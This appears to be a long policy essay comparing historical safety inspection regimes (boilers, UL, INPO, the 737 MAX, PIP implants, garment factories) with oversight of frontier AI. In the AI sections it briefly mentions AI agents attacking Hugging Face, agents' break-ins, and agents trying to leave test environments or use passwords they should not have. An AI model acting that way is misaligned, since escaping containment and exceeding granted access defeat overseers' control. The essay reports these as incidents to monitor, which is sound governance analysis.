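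The idea of combining boiler inspection with insurance came from Britain. An association of steam users in Manchester had at first offered inspections without insurance, according to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper. A British company founded in 1859 was the first to offer both.

In January 1871, HSB's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a contemporary report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). That is about one dangerous defect for every six boilers. The inspectors looked inside 363 of the boilers and tested 106 by hydraulic pressure, which means filling a boiler with water and raising the pressure with a pump. Water stores little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks during the test instead of exploding.

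The boilers in HSB's care seem to have done well. In one month of 1869, only one of about 2,500 was damaged, and only slightly, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. But those figures came from HSB itself, and owners who chose to pay for inspections may already have been more careful than others.

Voluntary inspection did not stop boiler explosions nationwide. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881 that HSB had recorded 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. That was about twice the rate of the 1850s, though the country almost certainly had many more boilers by then, so the risk from each one may have fallen. But insurers could inspect only boilers whose owners wanted insurance, and ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes consistent inspections and operating guidelines in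 this period as virtually nonexistent.

On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and brought down the building. Burning coals then set fire to the wreckage, with many survivors trapped inside. The explosion killed 58 people and injured 117. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, the disaster pushed Massachusetts to set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908.

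The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then produced a code that other states could use. It formed a committee in 1911 and published the 114-page first edition in 1915. Volunteers from manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies wrote the code, which covered the design, construction, inspection and testing of boilers. Today 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of it by law.

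The law covered factories that HSB could not reach because they went without insurance. Once a state had adopted the code, no factory there could legally install a boiler that fell short of it. The code also required part of the checking to be done during manufacture, before the boiler was used. HSB's own specifications, the "Hartford Standards", had already spread among boiler makers, so lawmakers and engineers had decades of experience to draw on.

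*Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, credits codes and standards with making catastrophic failures rare. They probably do deserve much of the credit, because they dealt directly with the defects that inspectors kept finding. Better steel must have helped too, as must factories' switch from steam engines to electric motors, which left fewer boilers near workers. Comparing states that adopted the code early with those that adopted it late would be a firmer test.

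### Electrical goods

Electricity created new fire risks, and insurers had to pay for the damage. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, which ran without a major electrical fire. The next year, with money from local fire insurers, he founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test products, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History* and later accounts of the company.

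UL's best-known power came from its mark. In 1903 a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed about 600 people. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* recounts that Merrill was struck by how easily anyone could sell fire-protection equipment that did not work. Buyers cannot test an extinguisher without using it up, so they may not learn that it is useless until a building is burning. In 1906 UL therefore began putting labels on products it had tested. By 1923 more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried a UL label, and UL marks now go on more than 22 billion products a year.

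UL's engineers checked whether household goods could give someone a shock, start a fire or cause an injury. The encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* records that UL listed no flat irons until 1926, when one with automatic temperature control passed its tests. UL therefore withheld its label from a whole class of common products for two decades after introducing it, as a certifier must be willing to do for its mark to mean anything.

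UL also limited what it claimed through its mark. In 1913 it replaced the word "approved" with "Listed and Inspected". An introduction to Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) warns that the label guarantees only that a device meets safety standards for fire hazards, not that it works properly; a television with a terrible picture could still pass.

Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, and the same arrangement failed badly in Gujarat. One difference is that fire insurers sponsored UL and stood to lose money if it passed dangerous goods. UL also had a reputation to protect, since manufacturers would soon have seen little value in a label that appeared on burnt-out appliances.

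Building codes and large retailers gradually made the UL mark hard to avoid. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 destroyed 25,000 buildings, UL helped the insurers' national board write building codes, and it contributed to the early national electrical codes. When a city adopted such a code, the insurers' preferences became law. Large retailers could apply similar pressure by refusing to stock unlisted goods, because they may be sued for selling a faulty product such as a heater. The federal workplace safety agency now approves and supervises UL and several competing laboratories that test equipment.

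The 22 billion labels are good evidence that a voluntary mark can spread through an entire market, but much weaker evidence that the mark reduced fires. Circuit breakers, wiring and fire brigades all improved over the same century, and buildings became less flammable, so we can't tell from the number of labels how many fires would have happened without them.

### Nuclear power plants

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident released some radiation and cost billions of dollars in damage, clean-up and lawsuits. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to whatever the government required.

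The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and by the end of 1980 every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the first in-depth account of what followed and calls the success of self-regulation surprising. The utilities were hostages of each other because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

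The utilities were also financially exposed to one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, reactor owners share the cost if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who strongly prefers INPO to the government regulator, argues that the utilities realized they were insuring one another only after Three Mile Island.

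The utilities fund INPO and their chief executives sit on its board, so it is not strictly a third party, but no utility controls the inspection of its own plant. In INPO's classic inspections, about 20 people spent two weeks on site. The team included permanent staff, people on long loan from the industry, and peers from other companies. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies, examined maintenance and training, and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

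INPO then shows the grades to the utilities' chief executives, who can act on them, but not to the public. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathers the executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has had to explain on the spot what went wrong. At a dinner for all attendees, INPO names only the plants with the top grade.

INPO argues that secrecy helps its inspectors because staff speak more freely if their words will not end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. It says this in its section of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether INPO grades too kindly. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be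 impartial.

Plants with good grades also pay less for insurance, because INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own. The insurer expects its members to belong to INPO or to show that they have equivalent oversight. INPO can suspend a utility that ignores it, which would put the utility's insurance at risk.

Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it, according to a presentation by Wallace on self-regulation. INPO now has a budget of about $110 million a year, more than $1 million for each American reactor. It also pays salaries that compete with the industry's, which government inspectorates often cannot do.

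### Would INPO have worked without the regulator?

Claims Journal (2010) attributes INPO's influence to top executives' involvement and tough private criticism, rather than to federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment. The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that federal authority also mattered.

Starting in December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, including operators asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the response, so it sent more inspectors and more strongly worded letters. The plant kept running until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to shut down in 1987. The owner proposed a recovery plan, but a panel convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

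INPO's criticism came from experts, so the owner could not dismiss it as the work of ignorant officials, and the NRC backed it with an order the owner had to obey. The two organizations still work this way. If INPO learns that a utility has not reported a plant's violation of a federal rule, it must make sure the NRC finds out. Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation as neither perfect nor sufficient.

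### Did nuclear plants become safer?

In the 1980s, a typical American nuclear reactor produced about 63% of its maximum annual output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, it produced about 91% and had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, according to the head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

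Higher output is weak evidence of safety. After Three Mile Island, many plants began refuelling every 18 months instead of every 12, which by itself let them run for more of the year. Automatic shutdowns are a better measure because each one puts great stress on equipment and relies on safety systems that might fail.

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) followed 47 plants through 5,349 periods of operation to study unplanned outages, most of which begin with a sudden shutdown. It adjusted for the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage. The table shows the average risk of an unplanned outage while a plant was running, with the risk before the accident set at 100.

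| Period | Average risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | 100 | – |
| 1980–1985 | 80 | 73–87 |
| 1986–1991 | 51 | 46–56 |

The improvement came mainly at plants that had started with high risks, while most of the others showed no significant change. This fits INPO's practice of focusing its private meetings on the worst performers. Under honest audits, the dirtiest factories in Gujarat also cut their pollution the most.

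The study cannot separate INPO's effect from the government's. The NRC introduced its own plan within a year of the accident, redesigned control rooms, stepped up inspections, and later kept several plants shut for years. David and colleagues describe the safety drive as led by the NRC. Every utility joined INPO almost at once, so there were no non-member plants to use as a comparison. Operators also gained ten more years of experience running the same reactors, which may have helped.

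INPO's effect on training is hard to separate from the NRC's. Between 1979 and 1988, the number of full-scale control-room simulators at American utilities rose from 12 to 71. INPO accredited the training programmes, but the NRC also demanded better training, and nobody can say how many of those simulators utilities would have bought because of INPO alone.

Outages are also an imperfect guide to disasters. Of the 47 plants, Three Mile Island 1, the twin of the reactor that melted, had the lowest outage risk before the accident. A halving of unplanned outages is therefore good evidence that plants ran better, but only suggestive evidence that they became less likely to melt down. Over the whole period, it seems most likely that INPO and the NRC together made reactors safer and that each made the other more effective.

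### What made companies accept a checker

| Condition | Boilers | Electrical goods | Nuclear power | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident that prompted action | Grover factory, 1905 | Iroquois Theatre, 1903 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 2026 |
| Insurer with money at stake | HSB | Fire insurers | A mutual owned by the utilities | Some insurers are excluding AI |
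| Shared reputation | Weak | Moderate | Very strong | Uncertain |
| State backing | Boiler laws from 1908 | Building and electrical codes | NRC could close a plant | Strong in the EU; Illinois audits start in 2028 |

An insurer helped in every case, but oversight could work without a reputation shared across the industry. Most boiler explosions were only local news, so an explosion in Massachusetts did no harm to a factory owner in Ohio. Boiler owners therefore had little reason to police each other, which may explain why so many stayed out of voluntary inspection until legislators intervened. Nuclear utilities were judged together, and they set up their own inspectorate within months of the Three Mile Island accident.

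AI developers fall somewhere between the two. If one company's model helped cause a massacre, governments might restrict every company's models. But customers might also conclude that developer was careless and move to its rivals, which would then benefit. The more the public blames the technology instead of the company, the more reason developers have to watch one another.

### How far the likeness to AI goes

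Brundage and colleagues judge that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and they want it to borrow methods from older industries. Some of these methods should transfer well. UL can test one iron and draw conclusions about a million others of the same design, and copies of an AI model are even more alike. But a model's risks are harder to test because they depend on thousands of different uses, whereas an iron has one job.

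Inspectors of boilers and reactors also understood what they were looking for, because engineers can calculate how much pressure a steel plate will bear and how fast a reactor core heats up when it loses its cooling water. Nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights what the model will do with a new tool.

Frequent failures made it faster to learn whether oversight worked. With 170 boiler explosions a year, the annual count would typically vary by about 13 in either direction by chance, so a fall of 30% would have stood out within a year. If AI caused a catastrophe once every 20 years on average, and a new standard halved that risk, the chance of a decade with no catastrophe would rise from 61% to 78%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the standard worked.

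Nuclear power had the same problem, because meltdowns are rare. INPO and the NRC dealt with it by counting smaller failures, such as sudden shutdowns, that could lead to larger ones. AI developers could likewise count agents' attempts to leave a test environment or use passwords they should not have. INPO also circulates lessons from each plant's failures without naming the plant, a practice an AI oversight body could adopt quickly.

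Getting stations to report the same data takes work, however. INPO's Jeff Place said that all the stations his centre oversees, including those abroad, began doing so only about three years earlier (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The good record of Three Mile Island 1 also suggests that small failures may not reveal where a large one will happen.

Competition is the most serious difference. When the utilities founded INPO, most had a local monopoly and sold power at prices that state officials set, so they could tell a distant utility how to prevent a pump failure without losing customers. An AI developer that explained how it made its agents more reliable might be giving away its main advantage.

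Later events partly tested whether this cooperation could survive competition. After states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies that had to compete. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors before and after sale with reactors that were not sold, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors. An LSE summary (2014) reports fewer fires and lower radiation exposure among workers, though unsafe events are so rare that the estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in this line of research and found a much smaller and less significant effect.

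Competition to sell electricity does not seem to have made reactors noticeably more dangerous. But these companies were not in a race, because no owner could capture the whole market by skipping a month of tests. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly also stops earning money, so its owner profits from many of the same habits that keep it safe. INPO and the NRC also continued to oversee all the reactors, so the studies cannot show what competition would have done without that oversight.

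Companies that design new kinds of reactor are more like AI developers than utilities are, since they use secret designs to compete for investors. Place says some of them won't talk to INPO without confidentiality agreements, which INPO is negotiating, and INPO has had little contact with others, many of which make very small reactors. INPO has succeeded with utilities for more than 40 years but still finds it hard to bring in companies whose main asset is their intellectual property.

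AI oversight may also have less time to mature. The first ASME boiler code came 49 years after HSB was founded. INPO moved far faster, but most of the fall in nuclear outages came after 1985, more than five years after INPO began work. If an AI body took that long to win its members' respect, it would be learning to inspect one generation of models while developers were several generations ahead.

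## Why have certified firms and products still failed?

Outside checks have not always prevented disasters. The American aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. A notified body approved the quality system of a company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Auditors passed a clothing factory in Karachi weeks before a fire killed more than 250 people there. A well-known safety programme in the American chemical industry seems to have made no difference to how much its members polluted. Each check had a different main fault, and all of these faults could recur in checks on AI.

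### Checkers on the manufacturer's payroll

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

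The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. This is meant for low-risk or well-understood designs, so that the FAA's own engineers can concentrate on new and critical ones. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA gave Boeing more and more of the work, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

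The Boeing employees who did this work were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid and managed them. In an internal Boeing survey of more than 520 people in November 2016, 39% said they had felt "undue pressure", and four fifths of those had felt it more than once. They gave reasons such as tight schedules, heavy workloads and confusion about their two roles. The committee got the survey from a whistleblower.

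Some of these employees raised safety concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, because no rule required them to. The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail until January 2019, almost three months after the first crash. Boeing had also redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it more control over the aircraft, but had run several tests only on the earlier version. An AI developer would leave the same gap if it retrained a model after an audit and released it without testing it again.

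The FAA had punished Boeing before, but lightly. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations, so the initial payment was about 0.015% of that.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the count of delegated tasks comes from the Transportation Department's inspector general, and the survey comes from Boeing itself.

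Independent engineers applying the same rules might also have passed the aircraft. After the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review finding that Boeing had complied with the regulations in its handling of MCAS. The FAA has also delegated work for more than 50 years, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Delegation seems most dangerous when a design is new and the rules do not yet account for it, as with most frontier AI.

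In December 2020, Congress restricted the FAA's delegation of work to manufacturers' employees, but did not end it, through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, requires the FAA to approve the employees who do delegated work, and provides for fines against managers who interfere with them.

### A checker that read the paperwork

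The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. EU law put these in its strictest class of medical devices, so a notified body had to examine the design and audit PIP's quality system. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that time it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

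Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was using the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second court reasoned that announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected the company.

Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court what the law required of a notified body. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) gave an answer in three parts:

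- A notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records.
- If it has evidence that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
- Its work is meant to protect patients, but national law decides whether they can sue it for doing that work badly.

The first two parts are in tension. A notified body must investigate once it has evidence of a problem, but it is unlikely to find any if it announces its visits and never examines the accounts. A notified body could therefore avoid the duty to investigate by keeping its routine checks superficial.

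PIP deceived its checker, and a paper audit works only if the manufacturer describes its product honestly. But simple tests can be effective against this kind of fraud. If half of a manufacturer's batches contain the wrong material, an inspector who tests one random batch on each of eight visits has a 99.6% chance of finding at least one bad batch, provided the manufacturer cannot choose the samples.

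The law then in force already allowed notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland to make unannounced visits, ask for tests and demand any information they needed. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made unannounced audits mandatory, at least once every five years. AI laws that give auditors broad access could have the same weakness unless they also set a minimum that auditors must examine.

### A club that expelled nobody

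In the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. They had to keep reducing waste, for example, but not by any set amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

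*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked. The study used emissions records from 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted emissions by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly.

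Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not help its members than that it made them worse. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing public attention to non-members.

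They contrast the programme with the nuclear operators' institute, which was backed by a government regulator, and suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The chemical industry later added the outsiders but not the penalties. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in an early draft that the association launched compulsory outside certification in 2005. Accredited auditors had to examine every member's headquarters and a sample of its plants by the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

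The final version of that research, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), compared members' plants with others before and after the change. It covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

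These results are not very surprising, though they do not rule out a small benefit. The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety risks, not that it polluted less, because the programme set no limit on pollution. Government rules also covered 13% of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so many companies may have had little left to improve by following the programme.

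AI standards that are mostly about management procedures could fail in the same way, however independent the auditors are.

### A certificate for one visit

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reported that RINA, an Italian certification company, had certified the factory three weeks earlier. The certificate was for SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions.

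Accreditation is of little use if it doesn't cover the people who do the inspections. The scheme had the usual parts: one body owned the standard, another accredited the certifiers, and RINA was an accredited certifier. But according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*, RINA never visited the factory. It hired a local company, which the accreditation body had not accredited, to do the audits in June and July.

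RINA (2018) replied that the factory met the standard when audited but no longer did by the time of the fire. That may be true, but it would still be a serious failing. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days auditors came. If so, the auditors could have accurately described what they saw and still misjudged the factory.

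The campaign and RINA are on opposite sides of the dispute. RINA says it cannot release the audit report for legal reasons, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge between them. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire. Survivors described jumping from a window. An auditor could not have predicted the arson, but an auditor can check whether workers would be able to get out.

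RINA has faced few consequences for the mistake. In 2018, survivors' groups and their European allies filed a complaint with an Italian government office that handles disputes over corporate conduct. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

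### What the Bangladesh Accord did differently

In April 2013, seven months after the Karachi fire, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, the European-led scheme with outside arbitrators, followed within months. More than 180 clothing companies signed the legally binding agreement with Bangladeshi trade unions.

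The Accord's inspectors looked for weak structures, bad wiring and blocked escape routes, the hazards that kill people in factories. Their first inspections covered more than 1,100 factories and found over 80,000 hazards, according to IBTimes UK's *Audit at Garment Factories in Bangladesh Finds Over 80,000 Safety Hazards*. That is about 70 per factory. Just Style reports that 97% of the Accord's factories lacked a safe way out, often because of lockable gates or goods stored in front of the exits.

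Inspectors also returned often. The International Accord, which now runs the agreement, counts nearly 56,000 inspections at more than 2,400 factories in ten years, or about 23 per factory. A factory that refused to make repairs could lose the business of every company in the Accord at once, which mattered far more to it than a certificate.

Most of the repairs got done, though few factories finished all of them quickly:

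| Date | Repairs completed | Factories that had finished every original repair |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 80% | 120 of about 1,600 |
| January 2020 | 91% | 273 of 1,600 |

The figures come from FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* and The Financial Express' *One sixth of factories fix flaws, finds Accord*. The two columns differ so much because one missing fire door keeps a factory from finishing. Some of the quickest improvements were among the most valuable, such as removing lockable exits, which almost 95% of factories had done by late 2017.

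The Bangladeshi government ran a separate programme for factories that neither the Accord nor its American-led counterpart covered. The factories still operating had completed only 48% of their repairs, according to a government report for 2020–21 cited by Just Style. The comparison favours the Accord, but factories without big foreign customers probably had less money for repairs, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Repair rates also don't measure how many lives were saved.

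The Accord has since given manufacturers more influence. In June 2020 it handed its work in Bangladesh to a local council whose 18 board seats are split equally between brands, unions and manufacturers. Manufacturers may cooperate more if they have a voice, but they now help oversee the inspectors of their own factories.

### Can a certificate do harm?

Critics of certification argue that a bad certificate is worse than none, because people stop looking for dangers they think someone else has ruled out. An article published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that once the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi had its certificate, neither its owners nor its main customer, the German retailer KiK, had an incentive to make it safer.

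King and Lenox describe a related problem they call a "smoke screen". Outsiders can learn something about which companies are serious from how each one responds to public pressure. If the companies all join the same programme, they look alike, and a careless member can cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it was not negligent.

A weak certificate does harm when it replaces a better check. Suppose 20 of every 100 factories are dangerous and a certifier catches 6 of them, leaving 14 undetected. If buyers would otherwise have sent their own inspectors, who catch half, only 10 would have gone undetected, so the certificate made things worse. If buyers would not have checked at all, all 20 would have gone undetected, so the certificate helped.

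Few customers can test an AI model for catastrophic risks, so certification would rarely replace their own checks. It is more likely to weaken the law. The chemical industry started Responsible Care partly because it expected stricter regulation. Some AI proposals would weaken the law directly by protecting certified developers from lawsuits.

Better certificates can reduce the danger. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse when its assumptions stop being true. This rule would suit a case like Karachi, where RINA argued in its defence that conditions had changed within two months. But the rule works only if someone notices the change, so auditors would need to return unannounced or monitor the developer continuously.

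The Accord suggests another answer, which is to report the remaining hazards instead of awarding a pass. Readers are unlikely to mistake a list of unfinished repairs for a guarantee of safety. An AI auditor could not publish every weakness it found, because attackers would read the list. But it could publish how many serious weaknesses remained unfixed and for how long, and give the details to the regulator.

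### Which conditions does AI oversight meet?

The table compares the four failures with the Accord and with frontier AI. "Late" means the main reforms came only after people were hurt. The marks for Responsible Care describe the 1990s.

| Case | Independent checker | Access to evidence | Standard aimed at the real hazard | Sanctions that are used | Full coverage | Learning from incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
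| Boeing 737 MAX | No | Partly | No | Weakly | Yes | Late |
| PIP implants | Partly | Yes, but unused | Yes | No | Yes | Late |
| Responsible Care | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Ali Enterprises | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Late |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | Not yet | Partly | Partly |

Frontier AI does not fully meet any of the six conditions, but it comes closest on learning from incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published investigations of their agents' break-ins, and several laws now require developers to report serious incidents. But the companies still decide most of what outsiders see, as OpenAI did when it limited the excerpts in METR's public report.

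The European Commission can appoint its own experts, while American developers choose their own auditors. The in-house safety teams promised in the White House accord are closer to Boeing's arrangement, because their members will depend on the company for pay and promotion. An outside auditor could run an anonymous survey each year asking team members about pressure, and send the results to a regulator. Boeing's own survey found such pressure four months before the 737 MAX was certified, but Congress learned of it only from a whistleblower.

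Access is limited but improving. Brundage and colleagues say that current practice reaches no higher than AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels. The EU's rules may not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The Commission can impose large fines, but as of early December it had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic.

The most serious gap is that developers still face no common standard limiting catastrophic risk. If governments improve the auditors before setting that standard, they may repeat the chemical industry's experience after 2005, when accredited outside auditors checked every member but made no measurable difference to emissions.

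## Can certification bind developers in rival countries?

A country can enforce a safety standard only against developers it can reach. A strict national standard may therefore push developers to train their models in countries with laxer rules. Legislators may also refuse to pass one because a rival country has none. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration presents the contest with China as a reason to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

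The two-firm race shows why this worry is reasonable. If a checker covers only one of two countries, an unsafe firm in the other wins the race even if the checker detects every unsafe firm it covers.

A jurisdiction with a large market can extend its rules abroad, as the EU does by regulating foreign companies that sell AI within its borders. Such rules give it little control over a model that a foreign developer uses only in its own country.

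### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulators, instead of individual developers. A state would pass if it had written an agreed set of minimum rules into its law and could reliably enforce them. For example, it might have to license:

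- the development and release of models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations;
- companies that train models above a set amount of computing power;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

That first threshold dates from 2023 and is now a hundredth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, so it would need regular updating.

Certified states would penalize uncertified states by refusing to import products that rely on their AI, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing another country usually hurts the punisher too, so each state hopes that others will do it. If every member has already written the restrictions into law, the penalty applies unless governments act together to lift it. However, such an agreement is harder to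 start, and the departure of one large market might lead others to leave.

Some evidence supports relying on trade. A 2022 review of international treaties led by Steven Hoffman, cited by Trager and colleagues, found that most had failed to produce their intended effects but that those with trade or finance provisions did much better. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and nearly every country joined.

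AI would be harder to stop at a border than a banned chemical. A model can cross a border over the internet, and a customs officer cannot tell from a car part which model helped design it. Importers would need records of the AI used at every stage of production, like those certified timber dealers keep to show where their wood came from.

Each state would inspect its own developers, which would keep the most valuable secrets away from foreigners. Smaller states could ask the international body to inspect for them. But rivals would have to trust each other's regulators. China would have to believe an American agency's account of OpenAI, and the United States would have to believe a Chinese agency's account of DeepSeek. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence projects, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take longer. Certifying a rival's civilian industry would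 therefore do little to reassure a government that feared the rival's secret military project.

### Airlines, banks and ships

The proposal borrows from three existing systems. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground planes, but America's FAA assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can restrict airlines from countries that fail. Trager and colleagues report that China and the EU have related policies, so rivals already enforce some of the same safety standards.

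Restricting access to the American market can make a government act, though not always quickly. The FAA downgraded Mexico's air safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, while American airlines could expand. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. Thailand, downgraded in December 2015, took more than nine years to regain it. Even Mexico's 28 months would be long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models.

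The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, also examines whether states enforce the laws they pass. It puts states with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and asks members to take measures against the few on its "black list". Grey-listing carries no automatic penalty, but banks become more cautious. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Pakistan, listed in 2018, completed 34 required actions before the task force removed it from the list in 2022.

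The lists clearly get governments to pass laws and set up agencies. It is much harder to tell whether they reduce money laundering, because nobody can count the money that criminals hide. The lists also put less pressure on powerful states. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list.

Shipping is the clearest warning about lax jurisdictions. A shipowner can register a vessel in a foreign country, an arrangement known as a flag of convenience. Some countries competed for the registration fees by offering low taxes and light supervision. Many also left technical inspections to classification societies, private bodies that set standards for ships. Shipowners paid these societies and could switch to a more lenient one.

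In December 1999, the Maltese-flagged tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. RINA, the Italian group that later certified the clothing factory in Karachi, had classified the ship as seaworthy. French courts held RINA partly responsible for the spill.

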